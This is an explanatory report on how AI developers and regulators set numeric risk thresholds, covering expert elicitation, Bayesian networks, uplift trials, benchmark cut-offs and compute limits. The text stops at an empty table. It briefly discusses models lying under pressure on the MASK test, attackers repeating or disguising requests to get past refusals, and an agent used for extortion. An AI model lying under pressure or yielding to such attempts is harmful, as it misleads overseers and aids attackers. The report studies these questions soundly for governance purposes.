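*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot in which SaferAI tested the link between benchmark tasks and chances of success. The pilot covered a single step of an attack on a large American company. In this step, criminals who have already tricked their way in must create and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of doing this without AI at 25%.

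The researchers invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, and the published estimates come from seven of them. The specialists met online for two hours in two separate groups. They answered the same question for five Cybench tasks. For each task, they had fifteen minutes to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it briefly and revise their estimate. The researchers measured difficulty by the time the fastest human team had needed. The table gives the revised estimates of the criminals' chance of success.

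| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Only five of the seven have estimates for the three harder tasks, three in Group A and two in Group B. For the hardest task, estimates differed by at most five points within each group and by more than thirty between the groups. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought competition exercises were tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malicious software has to handle many connected problems at once. They also thought few criminals would know how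 to use a model well.

The five answers are therefore closer to two opinions than to five. One member of Group B said the discussion led them to base their estimate on how closely the task resembled a real network instead of how hard it was. Murray and colleagues' summary says that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise the criminals' chance to between 40% and 65%, but none of the five final answers for the hardest task is in that range.

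The pilot's figures can be worked backwards to turn a permitted uplift into a capability threshold. If the permitted uplift is 1.5, the criminals' chance is allowed to rise to 37.5%. Group A's average passes that level when a model can solve the task that took humans 42 minutes, and Group B's only when it can solve the 330-minute task. With the same baseline, benchmark and limit, the two groups' thresholds would therefore differ almost eightfold in the length of the task. More testing of the model would not settle which group was right, because they disagreed about what the test results meant. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises of this kind would not help, and that researchers should instead measure the steps of an attack more directly, for example in trials that compare people working with and without a model.

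The nine experts in the later ransomware study had weeks instead of hours, but they also disagreed. They differed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and their disagreement about these grew as the tasks became harder. This is a problem for setting thresholds, which are meant to mark abilities that models do not have yet. Some answers were odd, such as one expert's estimate that was three times lower than the baseline and another's use of the same figure at every level of difficulty.

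The simulated experts could not replace the human ones. On the ransomware scenario, their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of the other quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the estimated harm would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of its proper value. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to ranges that were too narrow, which left out some of the rare but very costly attacks in the baseline. They advise against using any of the exact figures for decisions yet.

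### Bayesian networks

SaferAI stores its risk models as *Bayesian networks*. These are diagrams in which each point stands for an uncertain fact, such as whether an attacker gets into a system, and arrows show which facts affect the probability of others. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the rest.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose that developers and regulators use these networks to set thresholds. The researchers, who belong to the Berkeley group that proposed intolerable risk thresholds, object that companies' cyber thresholds rely too heavily on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to harm. Most of the thresholds they collected use words such as "significantly" or "meaningful". Magic, an AI developer, has a numeric threshold, which a model reaches if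 it makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover previously unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. But justifying a threshold of ten times rather than three or thirty requires working backwards from a limit on harm.

A network can combine different kinds of evidence. Jackson and colleagues recount how, in early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. Such an incident is evidence about how many people can now attempt these attacks, though it is only weak evidence about a model's benchmark score. An analyst could use it to update only the relevant part of the network. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method by breaking phishing down into measurable variables, but they do not propose one definitive threshold.

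The pathogen example can show how an update might trigger a decision. Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of possessing a skill that would triple each group's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.3%. Without the skill, the model makes no difference. The average chance is then

0.2 × 0.3% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.14%

With twenty groups, this gives 0.028 expected successes a year, just below the limit of 0.03 (the baseline of 0.02 plus the tolerated 0.01). The developer now tests the model. A model with the skill would pass the test 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the skill rises to

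(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the model passes the test, the expected number of successes rises to 0.037, which is over the limit. If it fails, the probability that it has the skill drops to about 3% and the expected number of successes to 0.021. The expected number reaches the limit when the probability of the skill is 25%, so that probability becomes the threshold, and the developer does not have to prove that the model has the skill before acting.

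This is an advantage over a threshold that treats a capability as either present or absent, because test results are rarely that clear. But the network needs more numbers, and each of them can be wrong. If models without the skill would pass the test 70% of the time instead of 30%, a pass would raise the probability of the skill to only 24%, and the model would stay just within the limit. SaferAI expects the chance that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability to outweigh all the other inputs once analysts include it. Such a failure would lower the estimated risk in every scenario.

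### Two estimates for biological attacks

The risk from biological weapons is harder to estimate than the risk from cybercrime because there have been so few biological attacks. Two studies have nevertheless made numerical estimates of how much particular AI capabilities would add to the risk.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) built a simple model from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. He considered a hypothetical case in which a test showed that AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of the practical side of an attack also gave significant results. He concluded that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1%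 to 0.6%. He put the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Subject specialists and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

These figures imply that an average epidemic would kill about two million people, since 10,000 ÷ 0.005 = 2,000,000. If a government would tolerate only 1,000 expected deaths a year instead of 10,000, and if risk rose in proportion to the share of capable undergraduates, the threshold would be an increase of one percentage point. A trial with a few hundred participants could easily miss a difference that small. Righetti does not assume proportionality, and the true relationship might be quite different. But the calculation shows that a severe enough harm can make the threshold too small to measure.

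For its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. They directly estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people, rather than estimating the steps of an attack. They also estimated how that risk would change if AI models acquired certain abilities. The questions concerned 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

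The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if models had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Leading models already far outscore expert virologists on one such test, so part of this condition is no longer remote. The increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, because the estimates cover only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people.

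One result is a sixfold increase and the other a fivefold increase, but neither can be used to confirm the other. Righetti's figure covers only lone terrorists, while the institute's covers any human-caused epidemic of that size. The assumed abilities also differ, as do the absolute increases, which are 0.5 percentage points in Righetti's model and 1.2 in the institute's. A regulator that allowed an increase of one percentage point would accept the abilities assumed in Righetti's model but reject those assumed in the institute's.

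The institute has since tried to define the link between test results and risk before the results arrive. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey that asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial that the organisation Active Site was running with novices. Active Site also wanted them to state in advance how much each possible outcome would change their estimates of biological risk. Such a commitment, like a threshold set early, makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

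### Asking about the harm directly

The institute's study raises the question of whether SaferAI gains much by having experts estimate dozens of intermediate quantities from benchmark tasks if they can estimate the final harm directly. In an online discussion of SaferAI's cyber models, a critic argued to its researchers that an expert who could examine a new model and everything it can do would estimate the damage better than anyone could from its benchmark scores.

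His main complaint was that multiplying fixed quantities leaves out how they affect one another. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. An expert who estimates the total damage can account for all this, but SaferAI's models treat the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success and hold defences constant. He also thought agreement on narrow questions could be misleading. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the analysts have settled that question for them by choosing the structure of the model.

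SaferAI's researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older research had found that experts estimate better when a question is broken into parts. They conceded that this research might not apply to their kind of model, and that multiplying the parts together might cancel any gain in accuracy. But experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and the researchers feared that each expert would answer one broad question with a different, unstated scenario in mind. A single figure for the total would also not show which part of an attack AI makes easier, and so where defenders should concentrate. The researchers had not compared the two approaches, mainly because experts' time is scarce and expensive, but they hoped to use direct estimates of the total to correct the detailed ones.

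The critic is right about the interactions, and they can change a threshold considerably. In the pathogen example, the permitted uplift was 1.5 with twenty groups. Suppose the number of groups grows in proportion to their chance of success, because people are more willing to try something that works. Doubling the chance then doubles the number of groups, and the risk rises fourfold. To keep the total at 1.5 times the baseline, the uplift can be no more than √1.5, or about 1.22. Analysts who assumed the number of groups was fixed would set the threshold too high, even if all their estimates were correct.

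Asking experts directly for the total damage does not remove the disagreement in the pilot, however. The two groups would still have differed, and nobody would have known that the gap came from their different views of competition exercises. A direct estimate for one finished model is also not enough for a developer to set the threshold for the next one. For that, experts have to estimate the harm at several levels of ability, as they did for the Forecasting Research Institute. This seems the better way to find the threshold, with a detailed risk model alongside it to show which assumptions the answer depends on.

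Neither approach has been tested much against real events. SaferAI has proposed some checks, such as publishing predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people. One of its models also predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data. Security companies that track such attacks could test this, because the increase should be large enough for them to notice. If they see no increase, the model's estimates are probably wrong. Even if they see one, AI may not be the cause, because the AI models, the criminals and the defences will all have changed in the meantime.

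## From a capability level to a score on a test

A developer's capability threshold rarely specifies a test result. In the framework that METR excerpted, OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. No test reports results in those terms, so someone has to choose an indicator and a cut-off score.

Developers have used indicators as different as the score given to a written plan and the pace of their own research. Whatever the indicator, a developer that set its cut-off by working backwards from a tolerated risk should be able to explain why the cut-off isn't half or twice as high.

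### How much the model helps people

Anthropic wanted a test that involved real people and compared the model with the easiest alternative, the internet, because a biology quiz can't show how useful a model is in practice. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, the company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

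Anthropic set two cut-offs for this trial in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25% and the people using Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53. The uplift was 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.53 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

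Opus 4's score of 2.53 was therefore in the acceptable range. But Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out the dangerous ability, and released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, which scored 1.70, so the cut-off it applied in practice was between 1.70 and 2.53.

The upper cut-off, five times the control group's score, could not be reached. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also offered an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the control group was only 75 points short of a perfect score. Either version can be met only if the control group scores 20% or less.

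Halving the lower cut-off to 1.4 would have put all three models over it, and doubling it to 5.6 would have made it unreachable. The choice of 2.8 therefore mattered a great deal, but the system card attributes it only to a "threat analysis" and omits the calculation. Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. It also considers written trials a much weaker test than real scenarios, which involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It used a similar cut-off anyway, to be conservative.

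The multiple also measures something different from the uplift in a risk model. In the pathogen example, an uplift of 2 doubled a group's chance of success. Anthropic's figure compares marks, and every participant made at least one critical error, with or without Claude. Suppose that a plan works only if three separate parts are right, and that people get each part right as often as their average mark suggests. The chances of a working plan are then

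0.25³ ≈ 1.6% without the model

0.63³ ≈ 25% with it

In this case, a 2.5-fold increase in marks corresponds to a sixteenfold increase in success. Marks could also overstate the increase in success. If attackers mostly fail at laboratory work that written advice can't teach, the model might barely change their chance of success.

The uplift score depends as much on the control group as on the model. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.86, above the cut-off, and a three-point difference could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Anthropic measures success relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, while OpenAI's definition refers to those of 2021. A company that let its control group use today's search engines, many of which write answers with AI, would probably find less uplift from the same model.

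Few developers have produced such a number. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

### Scores on public tests

A public test is much cheaper than a trial with people. In 2024 Magic, a company that builds coding models, based a threshold on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming competition problems. Magic promised that if one of its models exceeded 50% accuracy at the end of a training run, it would add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. If those tests weren't ready, it would halt development until they were.

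Models have since far exceeded this score. AGI Clock (2026), an anonymous tracking site, reported a best result of 91.6% in June 2026, compared with 78% for human experts. A model well behind the leaders would now reach a 50% trigger.

Magic's threshold needed a different kind of justification from Anthropic's. A score of 50% on a set of programming puzzles only had to come early enough for Magic to prepare its tests before its models could do serious harm, and did not have to show that a model was already dangerous. A cut-off of 25% would have brought that work forward, possibly by years, at some expense. With a cut-off of 100%, the work would probably never have started. To choose a value in between, Magic would have needed a forecast of how soon dangerous abilities follow a given coding score, but the passages that METR quotes do not contain one.

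Magic's second trigger was a model that surpassed the best existing coding models. Magic would test any such model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This trigger doesn't go out of date as the industry improves, but it has the same weakness as the comparisons with competitors in earlier frameworks. If the leading models are already dangerous, a company just behind them never reaches the trigger.

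### Failure rates

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, chose numbers that describe how a model behaves instead of what it can do. In the risk management framework it published in August 2025, it would deploy a model only if it met two limits. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

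A limit on answers is closer to harm than a coding score, because a model that refuses to help is safer than one that helps. But attackers can ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of an answer after 14 attempts:

1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup> ≈ 51%

Halving the limit to 1 in 40 would raise this to 28 attempts, and doubling it to 1 in 10 would lower it to seven. None of these limits would stop a patient attacker. However, refusals are not really independent. A model might reliably refuse 96% of the questions and answer the other 4%, and whether that is tolerable depends on which questions it answers. The rate also depends on how testers phrase the questions, since a model can refuse a blunt request and answer a disguised one.

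The limit for dishonesty is even harder to defend. A model that lied under pressure in 49% of cases would pass, and even half the limit would allow lies in almost a quarter of cases. xAI uses MASK as evidence about the loss of control over AI systems, but SaferAI's reviewers found that xAI had not defined how much of that risk it would tolerate. Without that definition, xAI had no basis for deriving a maximum rate of lying.

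### Matching the experts

Many developers compare models with human specialists. They reason that novices are held back mainly by having no expert to ask, so a model becomes dangerous when it can take the expert's place. One of Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4 was a set of virology questions from SecureBio that combined text with images. Each question had several correct answers, and a model got credit only if it chose all of them and nothing else. Human experts averaged 22.1% under these rules, and Anthropic used that average as its cut-off.

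Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded the experts' score. Sonnet 4 exceeded it too, but Anthropic released that model under its ordinary safeguards because other evidence suggested that it was not dangerous enough to need more. By then, reaching the experts' score was a reason to disregard the test rather than to add safeguards.

A second test in the same system card gave almost the opposite result. Deloitte's specialists wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of human experts. Anthropic would consider the threshold reached if a model matched or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, which means at least 27. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 beat the experts on 17, and two earlier Claude models had beaten them on 18.

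"As good as an expert" can therefore mean very different cut-offs. Anthropic used the experts' average score as the cut-off on one test, and on the other required a model to match or beat them 80% of the time. All four models would have passed the second test if Anthropic had required only 40%. Anthropic also regarded that test's results as unreliable because people marked the answers by hand.

Expert performance is a convenient threshold for developers, but danger may begin below or above it. A model half as good as an expert could greatly help someone who has no expert to ask, while a model that beats virologists on written questions might still fail to notice that a novice has contaminated the samples. The experts' average of 22.1% also partly reflects the format of the test. With the same knowledge, they would have scored higher if SecureBio had given partial credit for each correct choice.

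### A doubled pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires AI to have doubled the pace of AI progress and kept it there. To measure this, analysts combine many benchmark scores into one index and compare how fast it rises in two periods. If a hypothetical index used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast, which is the ratio METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026.

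The analysts then have to decide how much of the increase is due to AI. Suppose the index used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, but 4 of the extra points come from a larger computing budget. AI can then account for an increase to only 16 points a year, or 1.6 times the old pace. A developer that attributed only 2 points to the budget would get 1.8 times, and testing the model can't determine which estimate is right.

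Anthropic ran into this difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the company's tests, staff could confidently trace some gains to human research, and when they investigated early claims of large gains from AI, the claims did not hold up. The index also reflected work done with earlier models instead of Mythos Preview.

OpenAI acknowledges this delay in its definition of fully automated research, which treats a sharp rise in the pace of progress as a lagging indicator and an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists as a leading one. OpenAI's limit is much higher than Anthropic's. For several months, improvements as large as the one between its o1 and o3 models would have to take a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024. Google once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration,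 but removed the figure in 2025 and now refers only to "historical rates".

A developer could choose between a twofold and a fivefold limit based on how long its safeguards take to build. If they take six months, and the developer can tolerate a normal year's worth of progress in that time, it can allow progress to run at twice the normal pace. If they took a year, it could allow no acceleration, and if they took three months, it could allow a factor of four. By this reasoning, a fivefold limit would give OpenAI about ten weeks to build its safeguards. The two companies measure from different baselines, so their limits aren't strictly comparable. But a developer that published its building time would at least show outsiders how it chose its limit.

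A limit of four would have been well above the top of METR's interval for Anthropic. Halving Anthropic's limit of two would give a factor of one, which means no acceleration.

### Two ways to be wrong

A model can pass a test without having the dangerous ability, or fail the test despite having it. The first error is a false alarm, which leads the developer to spend money on unnecessary safeguards. The second leads the developer to release a dangerous model with too little protection.

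Anthropic used a METR programming task, in which a model must remove near-duplicate lines from a file, to help rule out that a model could do a wide range of software jobs that take people two to eight hours. A model reached the cut-off if it did well in more than 20% of its attempts. Opus 4 did well in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both reached the cut-off, but neither could solve half of a set of 42 harder software problems. Anthropic concluded that the first task was no longer useful for this purpose.

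On another set of research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that Opus 4, though generally stronger, did worse partly because Anthropic had written the prompts with the older model in mind. Both scores were well below the cut-off of 0.6, so the difference didn't affect the decision. With a cut-off of 0.4, only the older model would have passed.

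Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the invented example of laboratory troubleshooting questions, where the cut-off was 80%, suppose that models with the dangerous ability score between 75% and 95% and models without it score between 50% and 85%. A cut-off at 75% catches every dangerous model but also some harmless ones. A cut-off just above 85% avoids all false alarms but misses any dangerous model that scores between 75% and 85%. Only an indicator that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors.

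The relative cost of the errors determines where the cut-off should be. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do twenty times as much harm as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. If p is the probability that a model has the ability, safeguards are worthwhile when

20p > 1 − p

or when p is more than 1/21, about 5%. The cut-off belongs at the score where the probability reaches that level. If the harm were forty times as great, the level would fall to about 2.4%, and if it were ten times as great, it would rise to about 9%. A developer could defend its cut-off with two pieces of information: the cost of each error, and how often models with a given score turn out to have the ability. The second is scarce, because few people have measured real abilities in enough models to compare them with test scores.

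Anthropic uses different tests to deal with the two errors. It designs *rule-out* tests so that a model that does badly almost certainly lacks the ability, though a good score proves little. *Rule-in* tests are much harder and usually involve a trial with people, so a good score is strong evidence of danger. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled the ability out, a score above 80% counted as evidence that the model had it, and anything in between called for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. The middle range allows for uncertainty, but three of these four results fell within it.

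### A cheap test before a costly one

Trials with people take too long to run on every version of a model. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a two-stage alternative. Developers would frequently run inexpensive tests with public questions, and a high score would trigger a closed examination by specialists in weapons or cyberattacks, who could use sensitive details that a public test has to leave out. The researchers wanted someone to check first that results from the two stages were correlated, since the public tests are useful only if they pick out the same models as the closed examinations.

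A hypothetical example shows why the first cut-off should be low. Suppose that 20 out of 200 models are dangerous, and the first test flags 19 of them along with 60 harmless models. Specialists then examine 79 models instead of 200, correctly flagging 18 of the 19 dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 3 of the 60 harmless ones. Now suppose that the developers raise the first cut-off, so that the first test flags only 14 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones. The specialists have only 24 models to examine, but six dangerous models are released without further testing. A false alarm in the first test mainly takes up specialists' time, but the second test can't find a dangerous model that the first one missed.

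Several companies have adopted versions of this design, as METR documents. Microsoft runs a quick assessment during and after a model's initial training and at least every six months, and studies any model with leading capabilities more closely. Meta first tests an early version of a model for the skills an attack would require, and tests the whole scenario only if the model has them. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies behind the leaders, lets them use low-cost tests until their models cross a threshold of general ability.

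G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, sometimes skips the second stage by comparing its model with another organisation's. If G42's model scores lower on relevant public tests than a model that is definitely below a capability threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below the threshold too. Anthropic makes a similar comparison between its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed.

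Such comparisons save a lot of work, but a model can be weaker overall and still be better at a dangerous task. A model trained mainly on biology might fall behind on general tests while becoming more useful to someone making a weapon. The first test therefore has to measure something close to the dangerous capability. Magic's policy covered both cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the coding test it chose was better suited to warning about cyberattacks.

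### What the frameworks leave out

SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. Eight scored 10% or less for numeric capability thresholds, meaning they barely mentioned them or left them out. OpenAI stood out for its fivefold limit on the pace of research.

The results for safeguards were worse. No developer scored above 10% for numeric standards that its protections against misuse had to meet, such as a maximum rate at which users could get around them. This seems harsh on xAI, whose limit of 1 in 20 is such a standard, though it is poorly explained. SaferAI also looked for evidence that a developer's safeguards, applied at its chosen capability threshold, would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. No developer provided this evidence in advance. Google came closest, scoring 50%,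 because it gave reasons for linking levels of security to particular dangers.

SaferAI graded only the frameworks, so it didn't count Anthropic's uplift cut-offs of 2.8 and 5, which appear in a system card. This makes the industry seem to use fewer numeric cut-offs than it does. But there is good reason to prefer a number in the framework, because a system card contains the cut-off and the result together, and a reader has to take the company's word that it chose the cut-off first. The reviewers also acknowledge that a developer could score well under SaferAI's method with a precise number that was far too high.

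Developers have given several reasons for leaving numbers out. Microsoft says qualitative thresholds give it flexibility across models and contexts while understanding of AI risk is still developing. Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyberattacks in its 2025 framework because it did not yet know where one should lie, or whether defenders might benefit enough from the same abilities to make stricter safeguards unnecessary. It also did not publish some cut-offs and results for its weapons tests because they were sensitive, but it shared the full assessment with its outside testing partners.

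The case for flexibility is strongest for scores on particular tests. Models overtook both Magic's coding score and the virologists' average so quickly that a framework built around either would soon have needed rewriting. But a company could still publish a provisional number with its reasoning, and replace it when a better test appears. Secrecy is easier to justify for the questions in a weapons test than for the pass mark. An attacker learns little from knowing that a company set the pass mark at 80%, but outsiders need that number to tell whether a model crossed it.

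## Limits on training compute and perplexity

A developer can't use a cut-off score until it has a model to test, and by then it has already paid for most of the training. Training compute and log-perplexity are available sooner. The developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use when it plans the run, and it can track log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, throughout the run. Neither quantity measures a dangerous ability, so a limit on either is useful only to the extent that the quantity is related to such abilities.

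### Counting the operations

Analysts can count training compute from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it. For an ordinary language model, the first method uses a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

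6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity that the run used. Microsoft trained its MAI-Base-2 model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. Assuming the run used 40% of that capacity, it took about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

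This is well above the EU's limit of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the American limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. But chips run about twice as fast in a less precise number format, and if Microsoft used that format at the same 40%, the total would be just over 10<sup>26</sup>. Only 80 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token, so by the first method it would have needed over 200 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, about 13 times as many as Llama 3.1. The run was therefore probably below the American limit.

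The European Commission accepts either method and, in its July 2025 guidelines, asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. That is a small error for this field, where estimates of how much a model helps an attacker can differ by a factor of ten.

### Two round numbers

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government about training runs above that size, or above 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order did not explain how either figure was derived. Both were stopgaps until the Commerce Department could define better technical conditions.

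No known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> at the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in the frontier AI law it passed that September. New York also used it in its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

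EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations in December 2023. The Commission explained that this captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the abilities of such models well enough. GPT-4's training compute was about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Both governments set their thresholds by reference to existing models, the Americans just above them and the Europeans just below the best, rather than working backwards from a level of harm they would tolerate.

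A model above the European limit is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on heavier duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission can also change the limit through a *delegated act*, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The AI Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

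The Commission kept the figure at 10<sup>25</sup> in its 2025 guidelines. By June of that year, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Compute as a first filter

Koessler and colleagues want compute to serve as a first filter, which could trigger precautionary safety measures as well as a closer look at the model. Compute suits this role because it is easy to count and hard to dispute. It is also expensive, so a high limit spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

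With a training compute limit, as with a quick capability test, missing a risky model matters more than flagging a safe one. The models that stay below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP are therefore more worrying than the growing number above it, which is mostly an administrative problem.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models now routinely outperform much larger ones from a few years earlier, because developers have found better data, designs and training methods.

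The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is well below the European limit and about a sixth of the compute used to train the original GPT-4, which V3 outperformed on most tests.

The general trend points the same way. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations by using

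10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 2<sup>36/8</sup> ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>

A fixed limit on compute therefore permits more and more capability each year, even though more and more models exceed it.

Hooker recommends limits that rise as the largest training runs grow. A regulator could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable and identify the leading models, but it would be a poor way to find dangerous ones. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 will not be less dangerous in 2028 just because larger models have pushed the limit above it.

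Ranking the leading models by training compute can also misjudge which is more capable. Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was the stronger model, so a regulator who looked only at compute would have paid more attention to the weaker one. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the training that follows pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and this let it get better results from a smaller base model.

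Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in his September essay on slowing AI development that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed limiting a result of training instead.

### What Pachocki proposed

Jakub Pachocki made the proposal in a post published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. A model that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it only has to record where its predictions went wrong.

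Log-perplexity measures a language model's error in predicting the next token. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln p, and log-perplexity is the average of these errors over a body of text the model hasn't trained on. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

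OpenAI has tracked this number for years, and Pachocki published the scores of its models since GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column of the table converts each score into the typical probability the model gives the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

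| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
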